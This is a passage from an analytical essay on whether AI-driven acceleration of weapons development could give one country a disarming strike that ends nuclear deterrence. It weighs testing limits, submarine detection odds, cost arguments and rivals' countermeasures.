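People could also limit the pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a decade of tenfold progress to a century of ordinary progress in which everybody is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Officials would have to approve weapons, and soldiers would have to learn to use them, under that constraint. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, the former Navy Secretary Richard Danzig says that AI's military impact depends less on the technology than on how well armed forces absorb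 it.

Even software can take a long time to replace, as Pruet and colleagues illustrate with encryption. In 1994 a mathematician published a method by which a quantum computer could break widely used codes, and in 2015 the US standards agency announced a competition for replacements. They think organisations would have needed many years to switch even if trustworthy replacements had been available quickly.

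### A wonder weapon made of software

If one class of weapons that can be developed quickly could decide a conflict by itself, the slower classes would matter much less. Jim Mitre, a vice president at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, raised this possibility in his testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked what the US government would do if an AI company announced a model equivalent to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers.

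Mitre's first problem was a "wonder weapon", a capability that appears suddenly and gives its owner a decisive advantage. His example was a system so good at finding and using weaknesses in an enemy's computer defences that the enemy couldn't strike back with a cyberattack of its own. Such a tool needs no new alloy or test range, so it could appear within months of the AI that writes it.

Pruet and colleagues describe a related possibility, "spiky AI", which would be extraordinarily capable in a few narrow areas. Their example is also cybersecurity. A wonder weapon could therefore be developed before AI can do everything a missile engineer does.

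Mitre's example is narrower than a victory in war, however, because disabling an enemy's ability to retaliate in cyberspace would leave its tanks, aircraft and nuclear missiles in place. The attack also has to work completely, and its makers can be sure of that only if they know what is on the enemy's networks. They can test a tool very quickly on copies of ordinary commercial software, but testing against a secret military network is harder because a copy can only be as accurate as the attacker's information.

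In the same testimony, Mitre said that adopting a technology has mattered more in military history than inventing it first. That makes a lasting advantage from one sudden breakthrough less likely, though it doesn't rule out a brief advantage that does great damage.

### Finding every submarine

Nuclear deterrence is the hard case. A country has a second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with a devastating nuclear attack after suffering one. As long as it has this capability, even a much richer and better armed opponent has to be careful. The sensors and missile defences imagined by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would threaten that capability.

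In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the two Carnegie Endowment scholars doubt that this would be easy. They argue that an attacker would have to destroy all the opponent's nuclear weapons, stop the orders to use them from getting through, or intercept whatever the opponent launched. An attacker could combine these methods so that each would not have to be perfect, but the combination would have to be nearly perfect.

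Submarines are the hardest targets. They can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one could lose a large part of its country.

AI could help find submarines by combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. But developers would have to show that the sensors work at sea, in different seasons and waters, and against submarines trying to hide. That requires an enormous amount of proof. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that the opponent has ten submarines on patrol and a system finds each one independently with the same probability.

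| Chance of finding each submarine | Chance of finding all ten | Successes in a row needed to show it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 59 |
| 99% | 90% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 2,995 |

At one trial a day, the trials in the last row would take more than eight years. A navy could run several at once, and good models would reduce the number needed, as they do for missile flights. But all these trials would use the navy's own submarines or an ally's, so they can't show how the system would perform against another country's submarines, with different machinery and crews and perhaps a secret countermeasure. Assuming independence also overstates the attacker's chances, because one good countermeasure could hide all ten submarines at once.

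Mobile missile launchers, which Russia and China drive around on large trucks, are easier to see than submarines. But their owners can hide them in tunnels and under bridges or netting, and can build decoys. Sensor crews have to prove on land that they can tell a launcher from a decoy, and they can practise only with decoys they have built or already know about.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

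An attacker could test most of these sensors and weapons separately, at least in part, but not the whole strike. Winter-Levy and Lalwani point out that a country can't practise on its opponent's real submarines, launchers and command networks all at once. Even testing a cyberattack on a nuclear command network is unsafe, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a war.

James Fearon, a political scientist, makes a similar argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. According to its editors, he expects that the complexity of the task, the lack of real-world testing and the defender's many options will prevent a reliable disarming strike.

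Engineers working on a new missile can fire it, see it fail and fix it, but no government can fully test a disarming strike before launching one, and it might not get a second attempt. Automated researchers can only replace that test with a prediction, and Lalwani doubts that a president would risk the country on an AI system's claim to know where every Chinese nuclear weapon is.

Tracking is easier to practise than this suggests, because a country can secretly test it against the real opponent by predicting where a launcher will be and waiting for another sensor to confirm it. Better software could improve the results quickly. But the country would learn little from confirmed sightings about launchers that no sensor had ever seen, and it would need to know about those too.

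Winter-Levy and Lalwani also argue that even if the technology changed overnight, a military would need time to test it, revise its plans and train the people who use it, though they admit that nobody knows how long this would take. This argument is the weaker half of their case, because the Manhattan Project and Polaris showed how fast a frightened government can reorganise itself, and automated researchers could write the new plans and training courses. Even a government that moved very quickly would still lack a rehearsal.

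How certain an attacker needs to be is partly a political question. Many academics think even a 90% success rate would be useless, since the surviving weapons could still destroy many cities. But American policy has long put some value on limiting the damage, and a leader who sees a great difference between losing two cities and losing 20 might act on weaker evidence. Submarines make that a poor gamble, because missing one boat in ten could leave the enemy 200 warheads to retaliate with.

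### What if hardware became ten times cheaper?

Govind Pimpale (2026) makes the opposing case in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an article in the online magazine AI Frontiers. He thinks cost, not physics, has kept disarming strikes out of reach. He expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and manufacture. A country with a large AI lead could then afford dense networks of satellites and underwater drones to find submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors in space.

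Pimpale's argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. If a missile costs $1 million, a defender whose interceptors cost $10 million each loses the spending race, but one whose interceptors cost $100,000 wins it. Pimpale argues that a leading country could reverse the ratio while its rival still paid the old prices.

Cutting the interceptor's price from $10 million to $100,000 would be a hundredfold reduction. Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold reduction, which would bring the price down to $1 million, the same as the missile's. That would be a big change, but the missile's owner could still add decoys, which are cheaper than either.

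Pimpale supports the forecast with the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly. They spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and the remaining 31–51% on making and launching their products. If AI eliminated all spending in the first two categories, including the propellant and hardware used up in tests, total costwould fall by a factor of only two to three. For a tenfold reduction, the cost of making and launching would also have to fall by a factor of three to five.

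That is possible, because part of this cost is office work too, and suppliers' prices include their own engineering. Pimpale gives the example of a star tracker, a device that determines which way a satellite is pointing. It can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Most of the difference pays for research and qualification testing, spread over a small number of units. Larger orders would lower the price even if the testing took just as long.

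Pimpale argues from cost and says little about how long tests take, but cheap hardware also makes testing easier. The 230 successful flights needed to show 99% reliability with 90% confidence would cost $2.3 billion if each interceptor cost $10 million, but $23 million if each cost $100,000. A country with cheap interceptors could therefore build up evidence much faster than any missile defence programme so far. However, it would still be testing against its own targets, with decoys based on what it thinks the opponent's look like.

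His argument is stronger over a longer period. If the leading country kept its advantage for 10 or 15 years, it could test, fail and rebuild several times, and each round would be harder on its rival than on the leader. Winter-Levy and Lalwani allow for something like this. They say that what matters is whether AI progress turns into military advantage faster than the threatened country can adapt, and that dangerous periods could follow if it does. The US Navy offers a partial precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s it became rather good at tracking Soviet submarines, while they were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, but it never got close to being able to destroy all of them at once.

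### What a rival could do in the meantime

Other countries would notice if one of them filled the oceans with sensors or space with interceptors. Anyone with a radar can detect satellite launches and missile tests. According to Pimpale, the United States plans to launch the first satellite of a new radar network in 2028. The forum essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* notes that even the Trump administration's optimistic schedule for its Golden Dome missile defence was three years, which is long enough for a rival to build more warheads or sabotage the project.

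The rival can respond in many simple ways that don't need advanced AI, such as putting netting over roads, building decoys, moving its launchers more often, and keeping more submarines at sea or closer to home. It also has the easier task, because the attacker must be almost certain of success and the rival only has to create doubt. Each change can make the attacker's earlier tests out of date, so the attacker may have to prove again that its attack would work.

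A more ambitious rival could develop its own AI, protect its command networks and look for other ways to deliver nuclear weapons. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends a similar approach for the United States, which would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons, instead of relying on winning the race. The two sides could also negotiate limits on satellites or interceptors, though Pimpale doubts the leader would have much reason to agree.

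*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that all this only gives the other nuclear powers more time. China could use the time well because it has its own AI industry. Russia and the smaller nuclear powers might fall further behind each year until their deterrents no longer protected them. This is plausible if one country does stay far ahead, but it describes a slow decline over many test cycles rather than the sudden arrival of a wonder weapon.

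Warning is less reliable when the improvement is in software. Winter-Levy notes that a country could get much better at processing the intelligence it already collects without any visible change. Pruet and colleagues ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre, where outsiders would see almost nothing. If existing sensors already record enough to find mobile launchers, the missing piece is better software, which belongs to one of the fastest classes in the table. Existing sensors seem less likely to be enough for submarines, whose signals are so faint that finding them would probably take new sensors as well as better software.

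Pruet and colleagues offer a thought experiment about the slowest class. If AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, it would make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's 12 planned Columbia-class submarines went on its first patrol. A tenfold speedup looks too fast for a technology that engineers have to prove at sea, but even a threefold one would bring 30 years of progress in that decade. A navy can't redesign a hull that is already in the water, though it could change the submarine's routes, software and decoys much sooner.

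Some of these responses create new dangers. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents, and a government that fears for its command network may let junior officers decide when to fire. A rival might also attack first. Karl Mueller, who contributed to the collection with Fearon, stresses that leaders act on what they believe about a weapon, whether or not it works. A successful test against a few friendly submarines might give engineers little evidence that the weapon works and still frighten the other side. Pruet and colleagues add that a country is less likely to strike early if it thinks it has time to respond, so a long, visible series of tests may be safer than a breakthrough that the rival suspects but can't see.
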